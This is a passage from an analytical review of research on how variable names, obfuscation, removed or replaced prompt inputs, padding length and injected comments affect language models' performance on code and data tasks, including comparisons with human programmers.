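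*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example of a model that changes how it reaches an answer when the names change. The program computes a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose 2 items from 3. With a method named `binomialCoefficient`, the model recognized the formula and answered 3 without going through the loop. Rong and colleagues then obfuscated the program by renaming things, adding code that does nothing, and complicating the order of execution. The model now traced the program line by line and again answered 3.

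Using the name was quicker than working out what the method did, and just as accurate. It would have failed only if the method had contained a bug or had the wrong name. That is a serious weakness in a model that looks for bugs, but not in one that explains working code.

Rong and colleagues also found that obfuscation lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B on one set of Java programs from 94.6% to 85.3%. They then adjusted the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each part of the input receives, to favour the code that affects the output. This recovered much of the lost accuracy across the models they tested, without further training. Some of the loss must therefore have come from how the models distributed their attention, not from an inability to do the reasoning. But the scores combine renaming with three other kinds of obfuscation, so they don't show how much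 of this applies to names.

Using names is more clearly reasonable when a model summarizes code. In another experiment in *When Names Disappear*, the same four models wrote summaries, and GPT-4o graded them on a scale converted to 0–100. Renaming lowered the score for GPT-4o's own summaries of ClassEval classes from 87.3 to 58.7, and the other three models lost between 11.0 and 19.8 points. On LiveCodeBench, the average loss was about 3 points, and Llama 4 Maverick's score rose slightly.

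The difference probably comes from how informative the original names were. The median variable name has about 8 characters in ClassEval and about 2 in LiveCodeBench, so renaming competition code removes very little information. One ClassEval program implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o identified the game from the original code, but after the renaming it gave only an accurate line-by-line description of updates to a grid. A program's purpose depends partly on what its programmers intended, and the names are often the best record of that. The grading may also have made the loss look larger, because GPT-4o compared each summary with a reference, and a correct account of what the renamed code does would score badly if it left out the word "Minesweeper".

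### People and models on the same programs

If using names is reasonable, people should also do worse without them. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* by giving seven small models the programs that students had read for *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026). Fifty computer science undergraduates had predicted the outputs of 20 short functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript. For a given function, some students saw the original variable names, some saw uninformative names, and some saw misleading ones.

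Five of the models solved fewer than 16% of the original programs, so their scores could not fall much. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from the other two models with that of the students.

| Reader | Original | Uninformative | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
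| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| Experts | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

Uninformative names made almost no difference to either model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models depend mainly on names. Misleading names lowered the two models' scores by 12.0 and 10.8 points, but lowered the students' score as a group by only 2.4, which suggests that false names mislead the models more than they mislead people.

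Within the student average, though, beginners and intermediate programmers each lost about 8 points, nearly as many as the models, while the self-described experts gained 15. Le and colleagues suggest that experts pay less attention to names and reason from structure, which no model in the study reproduced. The evidence for this is weak. The experts' percentages fit 17 correct answers out of 42 on the original code and 15 out of 27 with misleading names. If those are the real counts, the gain has a margin of error of about 24 points and could easily be due to chance.

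In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, the original programs and every altered version except the misleading one named their function `myFunct`, so no person or model saw a true function name. The misleading version replaced this uninformative name with a false one.

Without testing a true function name, we can't tell whether the models' reliance on names is a shortcut or a reasonable use of the input. Suppose a true name would have raised the DeepSeek model's score by 12 points. Then relying on names would be a sensible policy that fails only when they are deliberately misleading. If a true name would not have helped, relying on names would hurt the model when they mislead, with no benefit when they are accurate. The results show only that these two small models were easily misled. The much larger models in *When Names Disappear* mostly handled misleading names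 better, but they read different programs, so size may not be the reason.

The four models trained in step-by-step reasoning tended to have difficulty with the same programs as students. Their correlation with student accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47. For the other three models, it was close to zero.

### Writing code from renamed examples

Tests of how models read code don't show whether names matter as much when models write it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *What Builds Effective In-Context Examples for Code Generation?*, tested this with 362 Python and Java problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Each prompt contained a problem and, as a worked example, the same problem with a correct solution, described only as the solution to a similar question. In principle, the model only had to notice that the two problems were identical and copy the solution into the required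 format.

Li and colleagues then altered the solution by replacing its names with numbered ones, removing its formatting, or rewriting it as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. The table shows pass@1 for Python, in percent.

| Worked example | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solution | 78.5 | 86.5 | 98.6 | 63.5 |
| Numbered function names | 69.3 | 82.9 | 96.7 | 55.5 |
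| Numbered variable names | 61.9 | 63.0 | 93.1 | 41.4 |
| Both | 58.3 | 55.5 | 89.2 | 42.5 |
| No indentation | 77.6 | 84.0 | 94.5 | 64.1 |
| Pseudocode | 75.7 | 69.1 | 87.0 | 56.4 |
| No example | 39.8 | 38.4 | 55.3 | 30.9 |

For three of the four models, renaming hurt performance more than any other change to the Python solutions. Qwen2.5-7B gained 48 points from the original solution but only 17 from the same solution with all its names replaced. The renamed program was still correct and appeared under an identical problem. "Shortcut" is a good description of this behavior, because a model that compared the two problems would have had no reason to ignore the solution.

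But the strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B, kept 34 of its 43 points of gain after full renaming, and it lost more from pseudocode than from renaming. The gap was wider in Java, where it lost 2.8 points from full renaming and 22.1 from pseudocode. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B also lost more from pseudocode than from renaming in Java. The pseudocode kept most of the original names, so in these cases removing the exact code did more harm than removing the names. Li and colleagues' conclusion that names matter most holds better for Python and for weaker models than it does in general.

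A second set of tests measured the effect of changing names while keeping them meaningful. When a language model replaced the variable names with precise new ones, scores stayed about the same or rose, so changing the names did not in itself lower scores. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, scored 98.6% on Python with both the original and the new names. But longer names of about three words lowered GPT-4o-mini's Python score by 8 points, even though they described the variables in more detail.

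Li and colleagues also replaced the variable names with common names unrelated to the variables' roles, either singly or in combinations of three. These did more harm than numbered names in 15 of 16 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini's Java score, for example, was 74.6% with numbered names and 58.3% with single unrelated ones. *When Names Disappear* found the opposite on average for LiveCodeBench, where misleading names did less harm than numbered ones.

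The task may explain the difference. A model that predicts an output has to use the program it is given, whatever the names are. A model that writes a program can ignore an example that seems irrelevant, and wrong names make a solution look like it belongs to a different problem. Ignoring such an example would often be sensible, since solutions to merely similar problems did not help these models. But here the identical problem statement should have outweighed the names.

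### The function name in a prompt

Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025), in *CodeSCM*, measured how much a model depends on the function name compared with the other parts of an ordinary prompt. They divided each prompt into instructions, code structure, the function name, and examples of inputs and outputs. For each part they estimated two effects:

- the total effect is the drop in pass@1 when they remove the part, or in the case of the name, replace it with a standard one;
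- the direct effect is the change in pass@1 when they alter the part without changing its meaning, for instance by adding a meaningless prefix to the function name.

The direct effect is meant to isolate superficial habits. A model that responds only to meaning should have a direct effect of zero.

On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the total effects for GPT-4 Turbo (early 2024) were 42.1 points for the instructions, 18.9 for the function name, 5.5 for the examples and 1.8 for the code structure. On a similar extension of MBPP, the name had by far the largest effect. Replacing it lowered the score by 42.9 points, while removing the instructions lowered it by 19.1. The two smaller models in the study lost between 4 and 11 points on these benchmarks when the name was replaced.

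The types of error cast doubt on whether the 42.9 points show that a model depends on names, although the figure at first looks like the strongest evidence of this in the literature. If GPT-4 Turbo had misunderstood the tasks without the name, we would expect more programs that run and give wrong results. Instead, the share of failures of that kind fell by 31 percentage points, and the share of programs that crashed rose by 32.

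One possible cause is that the programs no longer matched the tests. Gupta and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes replaced the standard name with the benchmark's original function name, which the prompt no longer contained, in 7.2% of cases on the MBPP extension and 11.5% on HumanEval+. A test that requires the standard name would reject such a program even if its logic were correct. These cases are good evidence of memorization, but they can't account for most of a 42.9-point drop, and Gupta and colleagues do not explain the other crashes.

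GPT-4 Turbo still solved about 40% of HumanEval+ without instructions, which Gupta and colleagues see as another sign of memorization. This is less convincing, because the prompt still contained the function name and examples of its use, which can be enough for a simple task. A programmer who sees `intersperse` and a few inputs with their outputs can probably guess what to write, and we would call that intelligent use of evidence.

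The direct effects support this more charitable reading. Adding a meaningless prefix to the function name changed GPT-4 Turbo's score by only 1.8 points on HumanEval+ and 2.8 on the MBPP extension. An odd name evidently had little effect as long as it still contained the informative words.

### Wrong names in working code

These studies all score answers, so they can miss an effect of names that leaves the answer correct. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) describes such an effect in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, where he tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March and April 2026. He gave false names to some of the variables in a JavaScript program that simulates forces between points. For example, he renamed the force that pushes points apart `attraction` and the factor that slows them down `amplification`. He then obfuscated the program and asked the model to turn it back into readable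 code.

The model kept false names in all 8 baseline runs and in all 5 runs with a second program, which finds the shortest path between two points. Yet in 15 of 17 runs with the first program, it put a false name in the code and described the operation correctly in a comment or in the accompanying text. For instance, it might write `attraction` and explain beside it that this was the strength of the repulsion.

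A false name used consistently does not change what a program does, so tests would not detect it. A programmer who later had to adjust the repulsion could easily change the wrong thing.

Guzmán Lorenzo told the model to check each name against the mathematics, and in another version warned it that the names might be deliberately false. The model still used the false names in all 12 runs of this experiment. When he instead asked for an implementation from scratch, `attraction` appeared in only 1 of 5 runs and `amplification` in none. On the second program, the same request led the model to drop the false names in all 5 runs.

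The model seems to have treated the task as a kind of translation, in which the names in the source should be kept in the result. It was not using the names to work out what the code did, since its comments contradicted them, so neither "shortcut" nor "reasonable use of evidence" quite describes this behaviour. Someone who wants to recover the original program might even prefer it, but it is harder to defend when the model has been explicitly told to check the names.

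The model kept even names that sounded implausible, such as `combustion` for repulsion and `invoice` for a distance estimate. But when Guzmán Lorenzo replaced all the names with a consistent set of engineering terms, the model corrected them in every run.

The study covers only two programs, and Guzmán Lorenzo judged the comments himself, knowing which names were false. In single trials on readable code, the model corrected the false names, so the effect may occur mostly in obfuscated programs.

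## The case that the result depends on what replaces the removed input

*When Names Disappear* replaced the same names in the same programs in four different ways. On LiveCodeBench, look-alike names lowered pass@1 more than four times as much as misleading ones. A drop in accuracy is the difference between results on two prompts, one with the original input and one with its replacement, so it can be large because of what was removed or what was added. Researchers who hold this view conclude that nobody can interpret a drop without knowing what the replacement was.

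### Three choices behind every removal

Covert and colleagues sort removal methods by three choices: how to remove an input, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarize the effects. Methods that match on the last two can still differ in how they remove the input. For example, scrambling an input measures how well a model performs with a wrong value, while training a new model without the input measures how well a model can perform with no value.

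The dispute over Shapley values is only about how to summarize the effects of removing inputs. Removing them a different way could change every score being summarized.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write a model's output with some inputs missing as an average over possible replacements:

f(x_S) = E[ f(x_S, r) ], where r is drawn from a distribution q.

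Here x_S stands for the inputs that remain, r for whatever fills the gap, and f for the output, which in a code test could be the chance that the program passes. Three choices of q are common, and each would treat the column name "smoker" differently:

- a fixed value, such as `col1`;
- a value drawn from the whole dataset, so that "smoker" might become "price";
- a value drawn from those that fit the remaining inputs, so that a column of "Yes" and "No" beside a comment about smokers might become "is_smoker", or "smoker" again.

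Covert and colleagues argue that only the last of these is consistent with the rules of probability. But it can understate how much a model relies on an input, because it measures only what that input adds to the rest of the prompt. For example, if the comment already contains the word "smoker", nearly every draw restores the original name in the table header, and the measured effect is close to zero even for a model that reads names only from the header.

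Unrealistic replacements can also make importance scores differ widely between two models that behave identically on every realistic prompt, because this shared behaviour does not determine what each model does with a strange prompt. Lin and colleagues prove that if the replacements are realistic too, the two models must receive the same scores.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They trained the language models BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) to classify sentences, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. They removed the same words in five ways: hiding them from the model's attention, putting a special placeholder in their place, deleting them and closing the gap, setting their numerical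 representations to zero, and averaging over plausible words that another model proposed.

Accuracy stayed highest when the words were hidden or replaced with the placeholder. On film reviews, cutting words out lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them, and replacing words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the placeholder. Replacing them with plausible words often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method.

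Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered text is to the model. This seems doubtful when the removed words are replaced with plausible ones. Replacing most of a film review this way can turn praise into criticism, and a model that then changes its verdict may be reading familiar text correctly.

*BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They replaced the most important pixels of images with an average value and trained a new classifier on the altered images. They argued that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because the pixels were informative or because the altered images were unfamiliar to the model.

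Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, because changing its input changed its prediction. A model trained on the altered inputs would be a different model. As with DataCoder, this reply holds for claims about what one model relies on, but not for claims about how useful the removed information was.

Hase and colleagues still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, for another reason. Suppose someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests it by replacing each word with the placeholder. Each word's measured importance depends on what the model predicts for the placeholder, which never appeared in that training. The prediction may largely reflect accidents, such as the random numbers with which training began, that people don't want to measure when they ask which words matter.

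Their solution is to train one model on both kinds of input by adding a second copy of each training example with most of its words removed. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on altered text rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the four replacement methods they retested almost vanished, so the model's unfamiliarity with altered text must have caused most of them. They did not retest replacement with plausible words because of the compute required.

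Most people who test a large code-generation model can't retrain it, but they can choose replacements that probably appeared in its training data, such as `col1`, which is common in public code. They can also use a check from Hameed and colleagues, who train a model on shuffled answers to measure how badly a model performs with no useful information. If an altered input pushes the score below that level, something other than missing information is probably responsible.

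When part of a prompt is removed, the natural floor is the score without the whole block that contained it. In the notebook study, both models solved more tasks with nameless tables than with no tables, so the values helped even without names. If the format had been confusing enough to outweigh that benefit, this comparison would have shown it, but it can't rule out smaller harm.

### Missing information and false information

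Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can lower performance. "Deletion" removes information the model was using. "Spoofing" supplies false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a combination that makes no sense. They argue that a measure of importance should capture only deletion.

They look for the constant replacement that does the least damage. A constant is the same for every input, so it can't carry information about any particular one. All constants therefore delete the same information, and if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. A random replacement can't do better on average than the best constant, because an average is never below the smallest value in it.

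Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as it worked out which of two people in a sentence had received an object. They replaced parts of the model's internal calculations rather than parts of its prompt. For the median part, replacing its value with the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as replacing it with zeros, 33.0% as much as using the average value, and 17.7% as much as using a value from another sentence. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the apparent importance under the usual methods.

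The proportions could be different for prompts, since the training data of large language models includes many incomplete and badly labelled tables, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose accuracy falls by 8 points when a column name is replaced with `unknown` in every task, and by 14 when it is replaced with `x7q2`. The missing name can account for at most 8 points, so at least 6 of the 14 must come from the random code. An experimenter can't try every constant but can try several. Because the smallest of several noisy drops tends to understate the true drop, it is safer to find the replacement with the smallest drop on half of the tasks and measure its drop on the other half.

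### Six replacements for one column name

"Removing a column name" can mean many different experiments, as the smoker task shows. Suppose the task's data has the header `age, smoker, region` and a first row `34, Yes, north`. The table below gives six versions of the header. Its entries are inferred from the task, not measured.

| Version | Header | What it tests | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
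| Deleted | `age, region` | Whether the model can manage without the name | Shorter prompt; the remaining names shift |
| Blank | `age, , region` | The same, with the other names in place | Looks like a damaged file |
| Random code | `age, x7q2, region` | Whether the name's meaning matters | Unusual name that is harder to copy |
| Synonym | `age, tobacco_user, region` | Whether the exact word matters | Longer and less common name |
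| Misleading | `age, birth_year, region` | Whether the model trusts the name over the values | Adds false information |
| From another table | `age, has_garage, region` | Whether the name has to suit the table | Adds false information in some draws |

Deleting a column name can give the model false information. With only two names left above three values, "Yes" falls under `region` and "north" has no name. Replacing the name with a blank keeps the commas, so the other names stay above their own values. But pandas gives a column with an empty header a name such as `Unnamed: 1`, so a model that has learned this convention might reasonably write `df["Unnamed: 1"]`. The program would then crash if the column is still named "smoker" in the real table.

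The other four versions have the same problem. If the experimenter changes the name only in the prompt, a model that copies `tobacco_user` will fail because the data file still uses the old name. To test the effect of the name's meaning, the experimenter has to rename the column in the data file, the earlier code and the comment as well.

A misleading name is useful when it points to a specific mistake. If a column of "Yes" and "No" values is renamed `birth_year`, a model that relies on the name might subtract the values from the current year, while one that uses the values would not, because they aren't numbers. A name drawn from another table isn't chosen to cause a particular mistake. For the same column, `has_garage` happens to fit, whereas `invoice_total` would be as misleading as `birth_year`. The average over many draws therefore combines harmless and harmful names in proportions that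 depend on which tables the names came from.

We learn more by comparing the versions with one another than by comparing each with the original. If the synonym leaves the score unchanged, changing the name does no harm in itself, and a drop with the random code is probably due to lost meaning or copying errors. If `birth_year` does worse than the random code, the extra drop shows the effect of the false suggestion. The new names should have the same number of tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text), because a short code such as `x7q2` can take more tokens than an ordinary word. Khoeurn and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents by replacing a tool with a substitute that shows the same information.

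### The effect of length

Removing one column name shortens a prompt by a few tokens, but removing a file can shorten it by thousands. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether length lowers scores by itself. They put up to 30,000 tokens of whitespace between a HumanEval function and the instruction to complete it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, solved 57.3% of the problems without padding, and its score fell by 19.4 points with padding. GPT-4o's score fell by 3.1 points with 30,000 tokens of padding and did not fall with 15,000.

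In a stricter version, Du and colleagues hid the padding from the model's attention but still counted its positions, so the model attended only to the original problem, with a long gap in the middle. Llama then lost 50.0 points on HumanEval. They concluded that longer input lowers performance even without any distraction.

Yinuo Liu disputes this conclusion in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026). In the main task, Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked the model for the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96 to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same text so that the model could not attend to it, accuracy fell to 48 to 54%. Visible text of the same length did not reduce accuracy, so length can't explain the loss. Liu attributes it to the gap in positions, which did not occur in the model's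 training. If that is right, a test meant to isolate the effect of length mostly measured distribution shift.

Liu also found that whitespace is a poor neutral replacement. On multiple-choice exam questions, the same model scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of whitespace. Replacing a long file with spaces could therefore lower a model's score more than replacing it with irrelevant prose.

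Contradictory statements lowered accuracy far more than neutral text did. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, five small models gave the correct code for the river 97 to 100% of the time when no other statement gave a code for it, but only 25 to 52% of the time when at least one other statement gave a different code. The same could happen in a code-generation prompt if a replacement name in the table header contradicts a comment that still contains the old name. But these models have at most 3 billion parameters, and looking up a river's code is much easier than writing a program.

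Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, tested the effect of length with coding agents on 50 web-development projects. They added a "skill", a file of instructions for a particular technology, to the agent's prompt. As a control, they added a skill for an unrelated technology, matched to within 5% of the relevant skill's length. The table gives the change in the share of tasks solved within two attempts, in percentage points.

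| Model | Relevant skill | Irrelevant skill of the same length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Yang and Fan call the middle column the effect of length, but it might also include the effect of false information, since instructions for the wrong technology can mislead an agent in ways that neutral text would not. Either way, deleting a long, useless file from Sonnet 4's prompt could raise the score by about 3 points. If the file was useful, a deletion test would understate its value by about the same amount.

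Averages can also hide the effect of padding on individual tasks. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks, none of them about code. The average score on each benchmark changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. But on one benchmark, GPT-5.4's score on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 26.2 points, after a correction for chance, while other questions became easier. Even meaningless padding can therefore change which tasks a model solves.

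Replacing an input with irrelevant text can affect the result indirectly, by shortening the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift (2026)* found that a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and longer inputs halved it. Other results suggest that a small amount of irrelevant text does most of the harm. In *The Intrusion Pathway (2026)*, the damage levelled off at about 50 tokens and depended more on the text's content than on its position. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing (2026)* reports little change when irrelevant text lengthened each item from about 136 to 326 tokens, wherever that text was placed. However, a marker showed where the irrelevant text ended, which may have made it easier to ignore.

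The best control for a long deletion is therefore to replace the deleted text with readable, neutral text of the same length. For a single name, the length of the replacement matters much less than its meaning.

### The comment experiment

*Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these controls in one experiment on the comments that a model writes at the top of its own program. The amount a model comments is a poor guide to how well it codes. Two models that each solved about 81% of LiveCodeBench devoted 0.1% and 71.4% of their output to comments. Pan and colleagues therefore changed the content of the comments and measured the effect.

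They asked three stronger models (Grok-4.1-Fast, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.7) to begin each solution with 5 to 15 lines of comments explaining the algorithm. They discarded the code and placed the comments at the start of a weaker model's answer, as if the weaker model had written them. The weaker model then wrote the rest. They did this with four weaker models, making twelve pairings.

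In the baseline, the weaker model received the same request as the stronger one and no outside comments, so it had to write its own. The experiment therefore compares a stronger model's comments with the weaker model's own, rather than with no comments.

The table shows pass@1, in percent, on the 757 problems that Gemini had solved.

| Weaker model | Baseline | Correct comments | Lines shuffled | One step made false | Comments on another problem | Random text |
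|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71.3 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 46.6 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 70.8 | 67.4 | 48.2 | 19.6 | 23.8 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 43.9 | 58.3 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| CodeGeeX4-9B | 26.4 | 52.3 | 45.4 | 28.4 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

Across all twelve pairings, correct comments raised pass@1 by 17.2 points on average. One problem asks how many words a person could have meant to type if they may have held down one key too long. For "aabbb" the answer is 4: the word itself, one version with fewer a's, and two with fewer b's. Qwen3-8B on its own multiplied the lengths of the groups of identical letters, which gives 6. Gemini's comment said to subtract 1 from each length, add the results, and then add 1. With this comment, Qwen3-8B solved the problem.

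Comments on a different problem lowered pass@1 by 20.8 points on average, and random text of matching length lowered it by 17.9, so the gain can't come from the mere presence of comments or from the extra tokens. Coherent but wrong comments did slightly more harm than random text. In about 10,000 paired comparisons, the weaker models solved 946 problems only with random text and 650 only with the wrong comments. Most of the losses were on easy problems, which the models could often have solved on their own.

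Shuffling the lines of correct comments left an average gain of 11.7 points, about two thirds of the original. The lines seem to work largely as separate hints, since shuffling a step-by-step argument would have reduced the gain more.

Pan and colleagues also used comments from the stronger models' failed attempts. These barely changed the scores, but Pan and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence that comments help only when the solution they describe is correct. The stronger models had failed on hard problems, and the weaker models solved only about 1 to 10% of them with these comments. Such low scores had little room to fall, and the problems may have been too hard for the weaker models whatever the comments said. The comments on failed solutions may also have been more tentative in style.

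A better test keeps the problems the same. Pan and colleagues had a language model take each correct comment block and make one central step false, for instance by naming an algorithm that would not work. This changed an average of 2.3 of about 10 lines, because lines that depended on the false step changed too. The comments kept about the same length and confident tone. The gain disappeared for all four models, and Qwen3-8B fell 5.4 points below its baseline.

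This loss could come from the missing correct step or from the false one in its place. Another of their tests helps separate the two. They had a model make every line of the correct comments vague without adding anything false. Compared with the correct comments, the vague ones lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 7.0 points and Seed-Coder-8B's by 5.3, while the false step lowered them by 22.6 and 16.4. The comparison is rough, because the vague comments still contained hints about the general approach and the tests covered slightly different sets of problems, but it suggests that false information caused most of the loss, as it did in Li and Janson's experiments. Changes of wording and length had much smaller effects. Paraphrasing lowered each model's score by 1.0 point, and cutting the comments to about half their length lowered Qwen3-8B's by 2.7 points but raised Seed-Coder-8B's by 3.4.

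Pan and colleagues repeated the main test on 130 Java and 61 C# tasks that require writing a complete class for an existing repository. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 had solved, they compared its correct comments with comments written for another task. In Java, the weaker models succeeded 75 times with only the correct comments and 9 times with only the wrong ones. In C#, the counts were 20 and 2.

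All of these comments were in the model's own answer, so the experiment differs from one that changes the comments in a user's code. A model can compare a user's comment, which is part of the request, with the instruction and the surrounding code. Here, the model had apparently already chosen a plan, and language models tend to continue what they have started.

This may explain why a short stretch of random text did so much harm, when thousands of neutral tokens before a question barely affected Liu's models. Losing the model's own comments is not enough to explain the harm. When Pan and colleagues told the weaker models to write no comments, Gemma lost 14.5 points, but none of the other three lost more than 2. The comments in the experiment also outlined a whole solution, while a comment in working code often describes a single line. The 20.8-point loss is therefore a poor guide to how much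 an outdated comment in a user's file would hurt performance.

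## Does a drop show use, or only that the task became unsolvable?

In the smoker task, only the output table shows that the new column must be called "smoke". A model that solves the task with that table and fails without it did rely on the table. But without the table, a programmer would also have to guess the name, so we can learn little from the failure about how the model works.

Average accuracy mixes such tasks with others that the model could still have solved. Suppose that removing an input makes a share U of the tasks unsolvable and leaves a share R solvable. Leaving aside tasks that nobody could solve to begin with, the drop in accuracy is

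U × (fall on the tasks that became unsolvable) + R × (fall on the tasks still solvable).

Only the second term shows that the model needs an input that the task doesn't require. We can't tell how large that term is from the total alone.

### What people could solve

Huang and colleagues asked three students and two data scientists to check 50 randomly chosen test tasks from the notebook study. For each task, they judged whether each of four versions of the context contained enough information to write the code, but they did not have to write it themselves. They could discuss the tasks and search the web, and they decided by majority vote.

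The table shows the share of tasks they judged solvable. The last two columns show each model's accuracy on the full test set divided by that share.

| Context | Solvable | DataCoder's accuracy as a share of this | GPT-3.5's accuracy as a share of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and text | 34% | 66% | 66% |
| Code, text, input table | 40% | 60% | 63% |
| Code, text, output table | 42% | 82% | 70% |
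| Code, text, both tables | 76% | 56% | 53% |

Removing the tables lowered the share of tasks that people judged solvable by 42 points, but lowered each model's accuracy by less than 20. Missing information could therefore explain the whole drop. If DataCoder's net loss came entirely from the tasks that became unsolvable, it amounted to about 47% of those tasks. Relative to the share judged solvable, both models' accuracy was higher without the tables than with them, perhaps because tasks that need little context are also easier. The models may also have solved some "unsolvable" tasks by guessing a conventional name.

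The interaction between the two tables appears in the human judgments too. Adding the input table raises the share of tasks judged solvable by 6 points without the output table and by 34 points with it, an interaction of 28 points, compared with 6.3 for DataCoder and 8.3 for GPT-3.5. So the models' interaction probably comes at least partly from the tasks, many of which nobody can solve without seeing the table before and after the step.

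The patterns differ for the input table. Removing it from the full context makes 45% of the solvable tasks unsolvable, but DataCoder lost only 18% of its original accuracy and GPT-3.5 only 27%. One possible reason is that people wanted to see both tables before calling a task solvable, while a model gets full credit for a correct guess.

Fifty tasks are enough for the main comparison but not for the finer ones. The percentages correspond to 17, 20, 21 and 38 tasks, each with a margin of error of 12 to 14 points. The results with the input table and the output table differ by one task, but the increase to 38 tasks with both tables is much too large to be chance. The interaction between the tables is above zero even with a cautious margin of about 26 points, though its size is very uncertain.

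The check has two gaps that more tasks would not fill. Huang and colleagues don't report how the models did on these 50 tasks, so we can't tell whether the models failed on the ones that people called unsolvable. They also didn't ask people about tables without column names or without data values. The study's best-known result, that column names matter more than data values, therefore has no human check. Yet removing the names is most likely to make a task impossible, because whenever a step creates a column, the code has to give it exactly the right name.

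### When the candidates are still there

In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2027) separate missing information from unused information more clearly than the notebook study does. They tested data repair instead of code generation. In the main test, a model receives 20 rows of a table that contains errors and returns a list of corrections.

One of their tables combines film records from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes. In 190 rows, values from the wrong source have replaced the right ones. For *American Ultra*, for example, the identifier column contains `american_ultra` instead of IMDb's `tt3316948`. In the same rows, the year column contains a range of three consecutive years instead of one year.

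Yang and colleagues then replaced the names of films and people with invented ones, made from either English words or meaningless syllables. They also gave each film a random new identifier. Nobody can work out a random identifier from an invented title, so these errors became impossible to repair. The year ranges stayed the same.

They sort errors into three grades, according to what the model can see and which format the reference uses:

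- A *locally reversible* error needs only a conversion, such as removing the comma from "1,000".
- A *constrained* error leaves candidates or patterns that narrow the choice without always settling it, such as a range of years.
- An *underdetermined* error lacks something essential, such as the link between a title and a random identifier.

The table shows how many errors of each grade DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired. The "other real films" are a control, described below.

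| Error | Grade | Original films | Other real films | Word names | Syllable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong identifier | Underdetermined | 78 of 190 | 75 of 190 | 0 of 190 | 0 of 190 |
| Range of years | Constrained | 173 of 190 | 183 of 190 | 35 of 190 | 25 of 190 |
| Comma in a rating count | Locally reversible | 2 of 768 | 26 of 1,000 | 24 of 768 | 90 of 768 |

The identifiers are an example of a drop that occurs because a task becomes impossible. Even for the real films, the prompt did not contain the correct identifier, so the model must have learned it in training. Whether a task is solvable therefore depends on the solver's prior knowledge as well as on the prompt.

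The years are more informative. Accuracy fell from 91% to 18% with word names, and the other three commercial models in the study fell from 171–176 correct years to 24–48. The names must have affected the answers, since the candidate years in the table had not changed.

The models probably recognized the films and knew when they came out. A model that always chose the middle year would get 167 of the 190 rows right. DeepSeek got 173 right, so at least six of its correct answers were not the middle year. With invented names, it mostly chose the first year and got fewer right than the 63 or so expected from picking at random.

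This is strong evidence that the model relies on the names, but weaker evidence that it failed at a solvable task, because the prompt doesn't specify which of the three years to choose. A person who had never heard of the film might pick the middle year, but would have no firm reason to.

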